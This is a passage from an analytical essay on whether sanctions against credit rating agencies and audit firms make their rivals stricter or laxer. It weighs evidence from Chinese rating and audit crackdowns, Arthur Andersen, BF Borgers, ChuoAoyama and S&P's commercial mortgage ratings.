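This campaign made leniency riskier for every agency but, unlike the 2018 suspension, removed none of them, so it freed no clients. An industry insider told Caijing that some issuers hoped to wait until the pressure eased and then get an AAA from a smaller agency, but that recently no agency had been willing to give one, preferring to lose the business. This is only one anonymous account, but it matches what the condition pV > g predicts when p rises and g does not.

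Many clients reacted by giving up their ratings. More than 220 issuers had stopped requesting them by late June, often to avoid a downgrade. In May regulators told some agencies to report any issuer-requested termination within three working days and explain the reasons, according to Caixin's *China Steps Up Oversight of Bond Rating Terminations* (2026). At the end of June China Chengxin said it would suspend ratings when clients failed to supply information. It withdrew the policy within days, after speculation that the policy was a way to avoid scrutiny, according to Caixin's *Top China Credit Rater Pulls 'Suspension' Rules Amid Loophole Flap* (2026).

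Agencies were more cautious about cutting the top grade. By 26 August they had made four downgrades from AAA to AA+, affecting two companies, while nearly 40 AAA companies had ended a rating. Three of the four downgrades came from China Chengxin and China Lianhe, the large rivals that had also become stricter in 2018. The downgrades were not just a late response to the market, because both companies' bonds had yielded less than 1 percentage point above government debt. By the end of July, that gap had widened by about 0.87 points for each company.

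The share of issuers with an AAA rating hardly moved, from 27 per cent at the end of March to about 28 per cent at the end of June, according to figures from the Securities Association of China. Reuters' *S&P Global Ratings warns of risks from China's generous credit ratings* (2026) reports that S&P's head of ratings for Asia and the Pacific, whose firm competes with the local agencies, was still warning in September that generous ratings were building risk into the market.

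The case of Zhuhai Huafa, a state-owned conglomerate with about US$62 billion of borrowings, helps to explain why. China Lianhe confirmed Huafa's AAA rating in June 2026 because it expected strong government support. Huafa later missed payments on two trust products and some of its bonds fell below 70 per cent of their face value, but it kept the rating, according to The Business Times' *Sudden distress at top-rated firm tests China's rating crackdown*. Fitch, which had rated Huafa BBB, cut it to BB+ on 9 November, Lianhe Zaobao's *惠誉下调珠海华发评级 称其获地方政府支持预期降低* (2026) reports. An agency may fear the consequences of downgrading a borrower this large more than a penalty for leniency, because a domestic downgrade could force some investors to sell and spread the trouble to other borrowers.

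## Whether other audit firms change after a suspension

Audit firms offer a second test of how rivals react, because a suspended firm's listed clients still need an auditor. However, audit quality is hard to judge.

### How researchers judge an audit

Serious audit failures are too rare for their number to show whether a rival firm has improved. If a rival audits 200 listed companies a year and misses a serious error in 1 per cent of them, it has two failures a year, and a drop to one could be luck. Researchers therefore rely on indirect measures.

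A common measure of audit quality is unexplained accruals. Accruals are the difference between a company's profit and the cash its business brought in. Suppose a company with assets of 1,000 reports a profit of 100 but took in only 60 in cash, because some customers haven't paid yet. Its accruals are 40. If a statistical model based on its sales growth and equipment predicts 25, the other 15, or 1.5 per cent of assets, is unexplained. A large unexplained amount may mean that managers overstated the profit and the auditor let them, but an honest company can also have one in an unusual year.

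The measure can also miss outright fraud. If a company invents both the profit and the cash, the two rise together and accruals don't change. In 2019 Kangde Xin, a client of the audit firm Ruihua, reported more than $1.7 billion of missing bank deposits, according to Global Finance's *China Scandal Halts Company Fundraisings*. Regulators found that its executives had inflated profits.

Restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, are firmer evidence that an audit missed something. But they can take years to appear, and they happen only if someone finds the error. A scandal may also lead people to check old accounts more closely, so restatements can rise even while current audits are improving.

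Auditors' own opinions respond faster. An auditor can qualify its opinion on a company's accounts or, in the United States, issue an adverse opinion on the company's internal controls, the checks meant to prevent errors and fraud. These opinions directly reflect the auditor's choices, but a frightened auditor can issue more of them without doing better work, just as a frightened rating agency can issue more low ratings.

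Researchers also use fees as a measure of thoroughness, because more thorough audits cost more. *The effect of enforcement action on audit fees* (2022) looks at fees together with the time auditors take to report. But after a suspension, the remaining firms may charge more just because they have one fewer competitor. Hours worked would be a better measure, but audit firms seldom publish them. Going Concern's *Fewer Auditors in the Game, Perfectly Fine Audits* describes research by Ciconte and Kitto that combined hours with restatements, inspection findings and accruals. Ciconte interprets the results as a sign that firms with persistently high profits provide better audits, which fits the argument that firms take more care when their licence is valuable.

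### The suspensions of 2017

Feng, Li and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Regulatory intervention and audit quality* that the 2017 suspension of two large Chinese audit firms had no positive spillover on other firms. They used difference-in-differences to compare the suspended firms' listed clients with those of other firms from 2015 to 2018. Over the two years after the suspensions, fees and audit quality rose at the suspended firms relative to the others.

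The main comparison can't support that second conclusion, because the other firms are the comparison group. Any improvement that all the firms shared would cancel out, as in the studies of rating agencies.

A test for spillover would have to compare the unsuspended firms with another group, such as Hong Kong audit firms that check similar businesses but answer to a different regulator. The paper's abstract describes only a comparison between suspended and unsuspended firms, so it gives no evidence for the claim that there was no spillover. The average could also stay the same if large firms became stricter and small ones laxer, as may have happened among China's rating agencies.

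The comparison group of supposedly unaffected firms may also have included some that were suspended. The two firms treated as suspended were probably Ruihua and BDO China, but Yicai Global's *China Orders Fourth Auditor This Year to Suspend Securities Business* lists four firms suspended in what appears to be the same year: those two and the smaller Reanda and Zhonghua.

In June 2018, the securities regulator was reportedly investigating Ruihua, BDO China and a third firm, Dahua, and had halted their work on listed clients' mergers, according to Liao (2018), in *Three CPAs Come Under Chinese Regulator's Lens*. The suspended firms may have improved partly in response to this new regulatory action, which also affected one of their rivals.

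Even if the rivals didn't change, the penalties may have been too light to affect them. BDO China's ban lasted two months and was its second in six months, International Accounting Bulletin reports. The accounting professor Paul Gillis wrote at the time that fraud was common in one part of the market and that regulators often tolerated it. Rivals who agreed with him would have kept a low estimate of p, the extra risk that leniency creates. A ban this short also frees up little business, so rivals have little reason to become laxer.

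### Chinese punishments from 2002 to 2015

Zhu and Ke (2018) examined the unpunished firms directly in *审计行业监管有效性研究*, published in the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics' journal. Starting with 19 punishments of 14 audit firms, they matched each client of a punished firm with a company of similar size, in the same industry and year, whose auditor had never been punished by regulators.

Around the time of a punishment, unexplained accruals fell significantly among clients that stayed with the punished firms. They fell by a statistically insignificant 1.5 percentage points of assets among the matched clients of unpunished firms, and hardly changed there the year after. Zhu and Ke conclude that unpunished firms kept their old standards.

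The estimate is too imprecise to support so strong a conclusion. The 1.5-point fall has a margin of error of about 2.4 points either way, so the true change could be anywhere from an improvement of almost 4 points to a deterioration of about 1. Unexplained accruals often amount to only a few per cent of assets, so an improvement of 4 points would be large.

A different problem is that Zhu and Ke's unpunished firms are those that regulators had still not punished by 2015. If a firm saw a rival punished in 2005, relaxed its own standards and was caught in 2012, it would not be in the group. The firms that remain may have been careful from the start, with little room to improve.

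Zhu and Ke also followed 60 clients that left a punished firm for an unpunished one. The main study of Dagong's rivals did not follow clients that switched. These companies' unexplained accruals rose by 0.233 relative to those of unpunished firms' clients, or 23 per cent of assets if the measure has its usual scale. Zhu and Ke take this as evidence that some audit firms may sacrifice quality to gain market share, as one would expect if the argument for laxity is right.

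But the result is statistically significant only at a looser threshold than usual, and its size is hard to believe. The corresponding estimate for the following year is 4.189, or more than four times a company's total assets. A few extreme companies probably account for much of both figures. The clients that left may also have been different to begin with. If the punished firms had become stricter, companies with something to hide had the most reason to leave, and their accounts might have looked bad under any auditor.

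Fees at the unpunished firms fell by about 10 per cent in the year after a punishment, which may be another sign of competition. Zhu and Ke think the market had started to reward the punished firms' better work, but rivals might also have cut prices to win clients. If so, they didn't need to be lenient, though a cheaper audit may involve less checking.

The study contains little about full revocation, because clients cannot stay with a firm that has lost its licence. Zhu and Ke do describe two revocations in 2013, in which the regulator withdrew the firms' licences for securities work but not the individual accountants' qualifications. Staff of Zhonglei joined three competitors, and staff of Shenzhen Pengcheng joined another. People in the industry call this "changing vests". A client can then follow its old audit team to a new firm, and that firm's average quality may fall even if its existing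 staff work as before.

Long delays may also have weakened the threat of losing a licence. Regulators punished Shenzhen Pengcheng in 2013 over an audit failure from 2006. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, losing a licence worth 100 seven years from now is equivalent to losing about 51 today. If leniency raises the chance of losing it by 3 percentage points, the delay cuts the expected cost from 3 to about 1.5. An immediate penalty would deter a firm that gains 2 from leniency, but the same penalty seven years later would not.

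### Spillovers from fines over exam cheating

The clearest claim that rivals improve comes from a study of penalties that did not include suspensions. In *Audit quality following regulatory enforcement against audit firms' exam cheating scandals*, Guo examined eight cases in which regulators punished firms in the KPMG, PwC and EY networks because staff had cheated in training or ethics tests. The penalties included a $50 million fine for KPMG in the United States in 2019. Guo measured audit quality by how often auditors issued adverse opinions on internal controls, using data on 5,243 companies listed in the United States between 2004 and 2023. Auditors issued such opinions in 6.9 per cent of cases overall.

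After a penalty, other audit firms in the same country issued more adverse opinions. Guo estimates the increase at 6.7 percentage points in one analysis and 2.9 in another. The text and table notes are inconsistent about which is which, but judging by the sample sizes, the 6.7-point estimate probably uses only auditors in the affected countries. The 2.9-point estimate seems to compare those auditors with unpunished auditors elsewhere, which makes it the better test of a spillover. It falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

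Guo found no significant change among other members of the punished firm's international network. If KPMG's American firm is fined, for example, the other members are KPMG firms abroad, which share its name but mostly have different rivals and local regulators. The contrast suggests that audit firms react to what their own regulator might do next. Only one of the two network estimates rules out an effect as large as 2.9 points, because the other is too imprecise.

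The spillover is less convincing because the punished firms themselves increased their adverse opinions by only 2.4 points, and it would be odd if a fine affected other firms more than the firms that paid it. Guo also calculates margins of error as if each client were separate evidence, although the penalties reached only seven countries or territories. Events that affected all of a country's companies could therefore make the result look more precise than it is. Most companies listed in the United States have American auditors, and for them the period after the first penalty starts in 2020. The pandemic may have weakened companies' internal controls that year, and Guo's adjustments remove only the part of its effect that was the same everywhere.

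More adverse opinions could also mean more false alarms. Guo checked this for the punished firms and found that companies with adverse opinions after a penalty were more likely to restate their accounts. But the calculation doesn't include a comparison with the period before the penalties, when adverse opinions may have predicted restatements just as well. Guo doesn't report this check for the rivals, so they may have become more cautious without getting better at finding problems.

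There is no obvious reason why cheating in a test should change how a rival judges a client's controls. The rival's most natural response would be to stop its own staff from cheating, and there are signs of that. Guo notes that after KPMG's scandal in Britain, Deloitte's British firm began to describe its safeguards against exam cheating in its reports from 2022, and EY's followed in 2023. These disclosures may not be a pure spillover, because in July 2022 the British audit regulator had asked firms for assurances about exam cheating.

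### Small American firms and their neighbours

An American study measured audit quality by restatements, which are harder to explain as mere caution. As Walker describes in *On Closer Inspection*, Michael Mowchan, Phillip Lamoreaux and Wei Zhang collected every enforcement action the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board published from 2005 to 2015. They grouped unpunished audit firms by size and by whether they worked in the same metropolitan area as a punished firm.

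One study found no general deterrent effect. Small firms produced fewer faulty audits after the board punished another small firm nearby, but offices of large firms responded only when it punished another office of the same firm. The reaction was stronger when the press covered the case more.

The researchers also looked at the first time the board revoked a firm's registration in each local market. Again, rivals reacted more when they were closer to the punished firm or the case got more news coverage. In further tests, auditors improved more if their clients resembled the punished firm's. Those auditors were probably best placed to win its clients, so if competition for a punished firm's clients usually lowered standards, they should have improved least. But they may also have had the most to learn from the case, because they did similar work.

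The pattern was the opposite among Chinese rating agencies, where the large rivals became stricter and the small ones laxer. A small American audit firm that sees a similar firm nearby lose its registration has good reason to think it could be next, while one of the largest firms may doubt that the board would ever ban it. A small firm has less to lose, which in principle should make it harder to deter, but a high perceived chance of a ban can outweigh the low value of its licence.

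### PwC's suspension and the earlier cases

In September 2024 Chinese regulators punished PwC's mainland affiliate over its audits of the property developer Evergrande. They fined it 441 million yuan, suspended it for six months and closed its Guangzhou branch, according to Lu, Sun and Huang of Hong Kong Polytechnic University. Insurance Journal (2024) reports that the affiliate also could not take on new state-owned or domestically listed clients for three years. An economist quoted in the article expected the other three Big Four audit firms to gain market share in the short run.

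The table compares this case with the earlier ones. The column on rivals' own risk is a judgment, because none of the studies asked rivals what they expected.

| Case | Severity | Publicity | Rivals' likely view of their own risk | Change at rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese punishments, 2002–2015 (Zhu and Ke) | Mostly short of revocation | Varied | Low, given long delays | No clear change, but perhaps worse audits for clients that moved |
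| Chinese suspensions, 2017 (Feng and colleagues) | Short bans | Moderate | Moderate, as several firms were suspended | No improvement reported |
| Exam cheating (Guo) | Fines and censures | High within the profession | High for exam cheating, unclear for audits | More adverse opinions in the same country |
| American enforcement, 2005–2015 (Walker) | Varied, including revocations | Varied | High for small local firms, low for large ones | Fewer restatements at small firms only |
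| PwC in China, 2024 | Six-month suspension and limits on new clients | Very high | Fairly high | Not yet known |

The fines in Guo's study were associated with a larger reported change at rivals than the Chinese suspensions were, so the severity of the penalty alone doesn't explain the results. This may be because the fines drove away few clients, which left rivals with reason to fear a penalty but few clients to gain. The choice of measure may matter just as much. Guo counted adverse opinions, which auditors issue more often when they are merely nervous, whereas Zhu and Ke used accruals, which depend heavily on the client.

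Publicity seems to matter mainly when people learn from it about the risk of punishment or the quality of audits. Ege, Wang and Xu (2025), in *The consequences of reputation-damaging events for Big Four auditors*, examined 110 embarrassing events covered by the media in the United States and found no systematic evidence that investors reacted badly. In China, Lu et al. found no significant fall in the share prices of PwC's clients when Evergrande defaulted in 2021. The prices fell later, as news of PwC's negligence emerged.

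Shares in companies audited by the other Big Four firms also fell, though by less. Investors apparently began to doubt those firms' audits too, which would give the firms a reason to be stricter. But share prices can't show whether the firms became stricter, and no one seems to have published a study yet of whether rivals' audits changed after the 2024 suspension.

The rivals had good reason to take the threat seriously. Earlier in 2024, regulators had suspended Dahua from securities work for six months over a different fraud, according to Caixin Global's *How to Pave the Road to Improved Audit Quality* (2024). Yang's *PwC slapped with record fine in Evergrande case* notes that the authorities had also fined Deloitte in 2023 over its audits of Huarong, a state-owned bad-debt manager. But few clients could fail as badly as Evergrande, so a rival might have decided that its ordinary leniency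 was safe.

Researchers can now use the 2024 and 2025 accounts to look for a change in other firms' audits. They could compare each former PwC client's last audit by PwC with its first by the new firm, and check whether the new firm also began to treat its existing clients differently. Dahua's suspension would complicate the comparison, because its clients were also changing auditors that year.

Hong Kong may provide a useful contrast. Yicai Global's *PwC Gets USD190 Million Penalty for Flawed China Evergrande Audits* reports that in April 2026 regulators there barred PwC's Hong Kong firm from taking new audit clients for six months. The firm could keep its existing clients, so rivals had less business to compete for than after the mainland suspension. But the mainland authorities had already punished PwC over Evergrande, so rivals may have learned little about their own risk from a second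 penalty.

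## What happens when a banned audit firm's clients must move

A banned audit firm's clients bring fees to their new auditor, but they may also bring false accounts. Suppose a client pays $200,000 a year for an audit that costs $150,000, and an undetected fraud would cost the auditor $5 million. If one client in 500 hides a fraud, the expected loss is $10,000 and the client is worth taking on. If one in 50 of the banned firm's clients hides a fraud, the expected loss is $100,000, twice the profit on the audit. The new auditor should then turn the client away, charge more or check harder. Those who argue that a ban makes rival auditors laxer expect the new auditor to offer leniency to win the client instead, but that makes sense only if the auditor thinks the risk is small or badly needs the business.

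A new auditor also has a reason to be strict at first. Investors blame the previous auditor for an old error reported in the new auditor's first year, but if the new auditor reports it three years later, they will ask why it approved the accounts in between. A strict first audit therefore doesn't show that the auditor will stay strict, and studies of forced moves mostly cover only the first year or two.

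### Arthur Andersen's clients in 2002

The largest forced move followed the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron. Enron announced in October 2001 that it would correct its accounts, and in January 2002 Andersen disclosed that it had shredded documents. Prosecutors indicted the firm in March, a jury convicted it in June, and it stopped practising at the end of August. In *An Analysis of Forced Auditor Change*, Blouin, Grein and Rountree (2007) counted 1,043 American companies that had to find another auditor and studied 407 that went to one of the remaining Big Four firms. Only 5 of the 407 moved before the indictment, and another 282 moved between the indictment and the conviction. Most of these clients, like Brickwork's, therefore left before the case was over.

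A 2006 study by Cahan and Zhang suggests that the new auditors treated Andersen's former clients as risky. Blouin and colleagues report that the study found lower unexplained accruals at these companies in 2002 than at other companies with Big Four auditors. Cahan and Zhang think the new auditors insisted on more cautious accounts because they feared lawsuits over what Andersen had approved.

The effect was significant only among companies that moved to Ernst & Young. All four firms faced the same courts and took clients from the same failed competitor, so fear of lawsuits should have affected all of them. The result may reflect Ernst & Young's policy or the particular clients it accepted.

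The US also passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, which made chief executives personally vouch for their companies' accounts and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). A simple comparison of accounts before and after Andersen's collapse would therefore be badly confounded. A 2005 study by Nagy, which Blouin and her co-authors also describe, found that unexplained accruals fell at Big Four clients generally after 2001 and fell further at former Andersen clients, so at most the extra fall can be attributed to Andersen's collapse.

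Cahan and Zhang compared companies in the same year, which removes any effect the law had on all of them equally. But the law may have had more effect on companies with aggressive accounts. Suppose it brought every company's unexplained accruals down to 3 per cent of assets. Accruals would fall by 3 points at former Andersen clients that started at 6 per cent, and by only 1 point at other companies that started at 4 per cent, even if auditors treated them all alike. That could explain a larger fall at former Andersen clients, but not why their accruals ended up below those of other companies.

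A simpler explanation is that accruals tend to reverse. A company that records next year's sales early reports higher profits this year and lower ones next year. If Andersen had let its clients do this in 2001, their accruals would have dropped in 2002 under any auditor.

Going-concern opinions, in which an auditor warns that a company may not survive, are more direct evidence of how the new firms behaved. Krishnan, Raghunandan and Yang (2007) found in *Were former Andersen clients treated more leniently than other clients?* that auditors gave fewer of these warnings to small former Andersen clients than to their existing clients, but more to large former Andersen clients.

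The Big Four were stricter with the banned firm's large former clients than with its small ones. This supports the view that they were worried about lawsuits, since investors lose more when a large company fails. If they had been using leniency to win clients, they should have been most lenient to the large ones, which pay the highest fees. The milder treatment of small clients could be a sign that they wanted to win those clients, but Krishnan and colleagues suspect that the Big Four had refused the riskiest small companies. Those companies would have ended up with smaller audit firms, where competition for clients may have worked differently.

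### Andersen's staff moved too

Many of Andersen's clients changed audit firms but kept the same audit staff. The Big Four took over Andersen's offices city by city, and 226 of the 407 companies hired the firm that had taken over the office that used to audit them. Casella Waste Systems hired KPMG in May 2002 because it expected Andersen's Boston team to move there. The team went to PwC instead, and within four weeks Casella had replaced KPMG with PwC.

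Companies with aggressive accounts were more likely to follow their old audit team to its new firm. Among the 407 companies, the chance of following was 56 per cent. An increase of one standard deviation in unexplained accruals would raise it to about 66 per cent, while having an outside shareholder with at least 5 per cent of the shares would lower it to about 42 per cent. Companies with aggressive accounts seem to have preferred auditors who had already accepted their accounting, while large outside investors seem to have wanted new auditors.

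The accounts suggest that the old teams did not carry on as before. Blouin and colleagues picked out the fifth of companies with the highest unexplained accruals in Andersen's last year and the fifth with the lowest. The table shows how far each group's unexplained accruals were from those of the middle three fifths, in percentage points of assets.

| Companies | Last year with Andersen | First year with the new firm |
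|---|---|---|
| Highest fifth, followed the old team | +15 | −1 |
| Highest fifth, chose new auditors | +15 | +5 |
| Lowest fifth, followed the old team | −14 | −4 |
| Lowest fifth, chose new auditors | −17 | −4 |

Much of the movement towards the middle would have happened anyway, because the researchers chose these companies for having an extreme year. The useful comparison is between the two groups that started at +15. Companies that kept their old team ended about 6 points lower than those that chose new auditors, with a margin of error of roughly 5 points.

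The former Andersen partners may have become careful because they lost money and standing in the collapse. If so, a firm's collapse may change its former staff more than it changes their new colleagues. The firms they joined might also have checked their work more closely, but the partners the researchers asked didn't confirm this.

The result rests on only about 80 companies with high accruals, and the researchers used which firm bought each office to infer which companies had followed their audit team. They had to leave out the Chicago, New York and Houston offices, whose staff often scattered among several firms. Houston had audited Enron, so the sample excludes the office where bad habits were perhaps most likely. The change in the law is less of a problem here than in Cahan and Zhang's study, since both groups were former Andersen clients facing the same new rules. But without other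 companies for comparison, the study can't show whether auditors were stricter with former Andersen clients than with their existing clients.

### BF Borgers' clients and the small firms that took them

Andersen's clients mostly went to large firms with valuable licences. The argument that a ban makes rivals laxer is better tested when the banned firm's clients go to small firms. This happened after the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in May 2024 permanently barred BF Borgers and its owner from auditing public companies. The firm had the eighth-largest client list of any American audit firm but only 50 staff, 10 of them certified accountants, the NZ Herald reports. The SEC found that at least three quarters of the filings by 369 clients between January 2021 and June 2023 relied on audits or reviews that fell short of the PCAOB's standards, according to Winston & Strawn's *SEC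 Charges Audit Firm BF Borgers with Fraud*.

Trump Media, the largest client, which runs Donald Trump's social network, had a new auditor the day after the ban, according to Accounting Today's *Trump Media replaces auditing firm*. Many of the hundreds of smaller clients would probably have a much harder search because investors could no longer trust their past accounts, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump Media Auditor's End Puts Corporate Clients in Market Void* (2024).

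The ban took effect just before quarterly reports were due. CFO Brew's *SEC creates special filing extension for clients of sham audit mill* (2024) reports that the SEC gave former clients 30 extra days instead of the usual five, partly because the supply of replacement auditors was limited.

Keohane (2024), in *Auditor changes roundup*, found that 149 clients had left BF Borgers by the end of June and that 47 firms had taken at least one of them. Two small firms, Bush & Associates and Michael Gillespie & Associates, took 14 each. Accounting Today's *Collapse of BF Borgers unleashes flood of new SEC audit clients* counts 125 former BF Borgers clients among the quarter's 330 new audit engagements. The other 205 were close to the previous quarter's total of 209, so the ban accounts for the whole increase, little of which went to the larger firms.

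So the freed clients went to the kind of firm at issue in the case for laxity. But a shortage of auditors reduces the temptation to be lenient. If 150 companies need an auditor and firms have room for only 120, the firms can choose their clients and raise their fees. If they have room for 300, they must compete for clients, and leniency is one way to do that. The same number of freed clients can therefore have different effects, depending on the remaining evaluators' spare capacity.

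A small firm that grows quickly may also do worse audits because it is overstretched, even if it isn't trying to please anyone. BF Borgers itself took on more new clients than almost any other firm in 2021. Bush & Associates gained a net 30 clients in 2024, according to Ideagen's *Auditor changes roundup*.

The SEC made it harder for the new auditors to overlook old errors. SEC staff (2024) told companies that their annual reports could no longer include BF Borgers' audits, and that a qualified auditor had to cover every year presented. A company's new auditor therefore had to re-audit past years, which gave it a chance to find mistakes it could blame on BF Borgers.

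*Restatements* (Jenkins, 2025) reports that former BF Borgers clients made 41 of the 479 restatements (corrections to published accounts) that American companies disclosed in 2024. Without those 41, the total would have barely changed from 434 in 2023.

Restatements often follow a change of auditor, even without a ban. PCAOB's *Data Points* shows that between 2005 and 2024, 29 per cent of companies with serious restatements had changed auditor the year before, while an average of 11 per cent of all companies changed auditor each year. A company that has just changed auditor is therefore about 2.6 times (29/11) as likely as the average company to make a serious restatement. New auditors may notice what old ones missed, or companies in trouble may change auditors more often.

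The restatements suggest that some of the new firms checked the old accounts carefully. However, 41 is few compared with the 369 clients in the SEC's findings. Accounts can be accurate even when the audit was bad, and some corrections will have come after 2024, but some of the new firms may also not have looked closely. The restatements are weak evidence of how strictly these firms audited later years, when they could no longer blame BF Borgers for errors.

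### The clients that left ChuoAoyama

Unlike full revocation, a suspension lets clients wait for their old auditor to come back. Skinner and Srinivasan (2012), in *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation*, studied a Japanese case in which most clients waited. ChuoAoyama, the Japanese affiliate of PwC, had approved the accounts of Kanebo, a cosmetics company that overstated its income by about 200 billion yen over five years. In May 2006, Japan's financial regulator suspended ChuoAoyama's audit work for two months, starting in July.

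ChuoAoyama had 469 listed clients, and Skinner and Srinivasan traced what 453 of them did:

- 199 hired a temporary auditor and then returned.
- 99 returned without hiring anyone in between. The law required them to have an auditor at all times, but the regulator appears to have let this pass.
- 155 chose a new auditor and stayed with it. About 50 of these went to Aarata, a smaller firm that PwC had set up with stricter standards.

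Aarata and ChuoAoyama, which PwC renamed Misuzu, together had 107 fewer clients than ChuoAoyama alone had before, a loss of about 23 per cent. Nearly all the departing clients left between May and July. None left between the end of the suspension and mid-December, when a second scandal emerged at another client, the brokerage Nikko Cordial. In February 2007 PwC announced that Misuzu would close, and its remaining clients then had to move.

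The first clients to leave were mostly those with the most to lose from a doubtful audit. A company one standard deviation larger than average had 55 per cent higher odds of leaving, and companies with better growth prospects were also more likely to go. Companies whose president or chairman was a leading shareholder tended to stay. Murase, Numata and Takeda also found, in *Reputation of Low-Quality Big 4 and Non-Big 4 Auditors*, that clients more concerned about their reputation tended to leave Misuzu.

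Clients that choose to leave a suspended audit firm may mostly want a strict auditor, which weakens the assumption that freed clients want leniency. Suppose 40 of a firm's 100 clients want a strict auditor and 60 want a lenient one. After a suspension, half of the first group and a tenth of the second leave. Of these 26 clients, 20 (77 per cent) want a strict auditor, so rivals can win most of them by being strict. If the regulator instead revokes the firm's accreditation, all 100 must move, and only 40 per cent want strictness. A suspension may therefore free fewer clients than a revocation but give rivals more reason to be strict.

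Japan's accounting institute also discouraged rivals from poaching ChuoAoyama's clients. But Japanese investors rarely sued auditors, so these rivals had less reason than Andersen's successors to fear inheriting errors.

Japanese audit partners sign reports in their own names, so Skinner and Srinivasan could see whether staff moved with the clients. The table shows the percentage of clients that still had at least one of the partners who signed their last report before the suspension.

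| Client's new firm | Moved in 2006 | With the firm in 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Misuzu (the renamed ChuoAoyama) | 85 | – |
| Aarata | 76 | 54 |
| ShinNihon | 0 | 53 |
| AZSA | 0 | 35 |
| Tohmatsu | 0 | 27 |
| Other firms | 0 | 27 |

Clients that left PwC's firms by choice in 2006 got entirely new partners. When Misuzu closed in 2007, it arranged for staff and clients to transfer together, so many companies kept a partner they knew. The 2007 figures probably understate how many kept their old team, since Japan also requires partners to rotate.

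Closing an audit firm is the harshest sanction, but it may do the least to separate clients from their old auditors, because the regulator has to find somewhere for both the clients and the staff, and it is easiest to move them together. The Andersen evidence suggests that moving them together does not necessarily make the accounts worse, but nobody appears to have made the same comparison for Misuzu's clients.

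### The choice facing PwC's clients in China

The 2024 suspension of PwC's mainland Chinese affiliate lasted three times as long as ChuoAoyama's and came at a worse time for clients. The Japanese regulator waited to suspend ChuoAoyama until most companies had finished their annual reports. The Chinese suspension ran from September 2024 to about March 2025, when companies with December year-ends were preparing theirs, so clients that waited for PwC to return risked publishing late.

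The Chinese sanction barred the affiliate from taking on new state-owned and domestically listed clients for three years. If regulators count a returning company as a new client, a company that hired a replacement for its 2024 accounts could not come back until 2027. ChuoAoyama's clients could use a temporary auditor for two months and then return, as 199 of them did. The Chinese sanction should therefore have made a much larger share of clients available to rival firms, and probably for longer.

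As in Japan, large companies had the strongest reason to leave PwC, and few firms besides the other three members of the Big Four could have audited the largest of them. Those three firms had much to gain, but they would also be accountable for the first accounts they approved at former PwC clients.

### Most clients of penalised Chinese firms stay

PwC's case is unusual in China, where a penalised audit firm normally keeps most of its clients. *Staying or switching*, by Zhang, Luo and Gao, examined 4,945 cases between 2008 and 2023 in which regulators penalised a listed company's auditor. In 4,411 of them (89 per cent), the company still had the same auditor when it published its next annual report.

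Even the 11 per cent of companies that changed auditor overstates the effect of the penalties, since some would have changed anyway. American companies also change auditor at an average rate of 11 per cent a year, according to the PCAOB, and most of them are not reacting to a penalty. The comparison is imperfect because the two markets differ and Zhang and colleagues left out routine rotations and mergers of audit firms. But the reasons the Chinese companies gave most often for leaving were the old auditor's long service, the end of a contract and business needs, which also suggests that many departures had little to do with the penalty.

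Most of these penalties left the firm's licence intact, so the study is mainly evidence about fines and other lighter sanctions. Suppose regulators penalise a firm with 300 clients. About 32 would leave at the Chinese rate, about 70 at ChuoAoyama's rate, and all 300 after a full revocation. Ten rivals would then gain an average of about 3, 7 or 30 clients each. A rival would be unlikely to relax its standards for 3 clients, some of whom would have been looking for an auditor anyway.

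The companies that did leave resembled those that left ChuoAoyama. A company planning to raise money from investors had about 1.7 times the odds of leaving, which would raise its chance from 11 to about 17 per cent. Companies with more favourable press coverage were also more likely to leave. Companies that had been with their auditor longer were less likely to leave, and ten more years with the same auditor would lower the chance from 11 to about 7 per cent.

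A full revocation breaks these ties, at least when the staff don't move too. Zhang and colleagues report that companies whose ties held had less reliable and less cautious accounts afterwards. That may be because the firm's work got worse, or because companies with weaker accounts had more reason to stay. Zhu and Ke's study of earlier punishments suggests the opposite, since unexplained accruals fell among the clients that stayed.

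## How sanctioned evaluators behave afterwards

Most sanctioned evaluators survive and have to compete again. They still stay strict only if pV > g, but the sanction may have changed all three terms. Suppose an evaluator with V at 100 and g at 2 loses 70 per cent of its clients after a sanction and expects to win them back only by being lenient. V falls to 30, and g rises to perhaps 4 because the evaluator now has so many clients to regain. It then stays strict only if p is above 13.3 per cent (4/30), compared with 2 per cent before. A regulator that checks the evaluator closely on its return might raise p that high, but one that treats the case as closed probably won't.

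A lenient return would also put pressure on rivals, because any that had become stricter in the meantime would start losing clients.

### S&P after its clients left

The most detailed evidence on how an evaluator regains lost business comes from a case in which clients left an evaluator that had not been banned. Baghai and Becker (2020), in *Reputations and credit ratings*, studied S&P's ratings of fusion deals, which made up about a third of the American market for commercial mortgage-backed securities. A fusion deal pools a few large property loans with many small ones and sells bonds, called tranches, that are repaid in order of rank, so the lowest tranche absorbs losses first. If the tranches below the AAA bonds make up 19 per cent of the deal, the pool can lose 19 per cent of its value before AAA investors lose anything.

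S&P's published criteria set this cushion at 19 per cent for a typical pool. In July 2011, according to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2015), S&P gave a preliminary AAA rating to bonds with a cushion of only 14.5 per cent. Investors questioned the figure. S&P then found that it had been using conflicting calculations, and withdrew its preliminary ratings from two deals. The withdrawal delayed a $1.5 billion deal that was about to close by weeks. Issuers stopped hiring S&P for fusion deals, and it rated none for more than a year, although it kept its share of other commercial mortgage deals.

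In September 2012 S&P published new criteria with a target cushion of about 20 per cent, which looked stricter than the old ones. S&P had supported the figure with an article about losses in the Great Depression. The SEC later found that the official who did the research had first estimated those losses at about 29.5 per cent, and arrived at 20 per cent after talking to the group that rated new deals and leaving out defaulted loans that took more than three years to resolve. When S&P tested the criteria on eight deals of the kind described in them, the AAA cushion averaged 18.8 per cent. S&P settled the SEC's case without admitting or denying these findings.

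Within weeks of S&P's new criteria, JP Morgan hired S&P and three other agencies to rate a fusion deal. By June 2014, S&P had rated about 25 deals under the new criteria.

In *Reputation and Competition in the Credit Ratings Market*, an earlier draft of their paper, Baghai and Becker (2016) compared S&P's grades with those of Moody's and Fitch on the same tranches. S&P rated 32 of the 153 fusion deals in their sample, which covered 2008 to 2014. Before July 2011, S&P's grades matched the other two agencies' on every tranche. The table shows how much more generous S&P's grades then became, with 95 per cent margins of error calculated from the draft's standard errors.

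| Tranches compared | S&P's extra generosity (notches) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.09 | ±0.06 |
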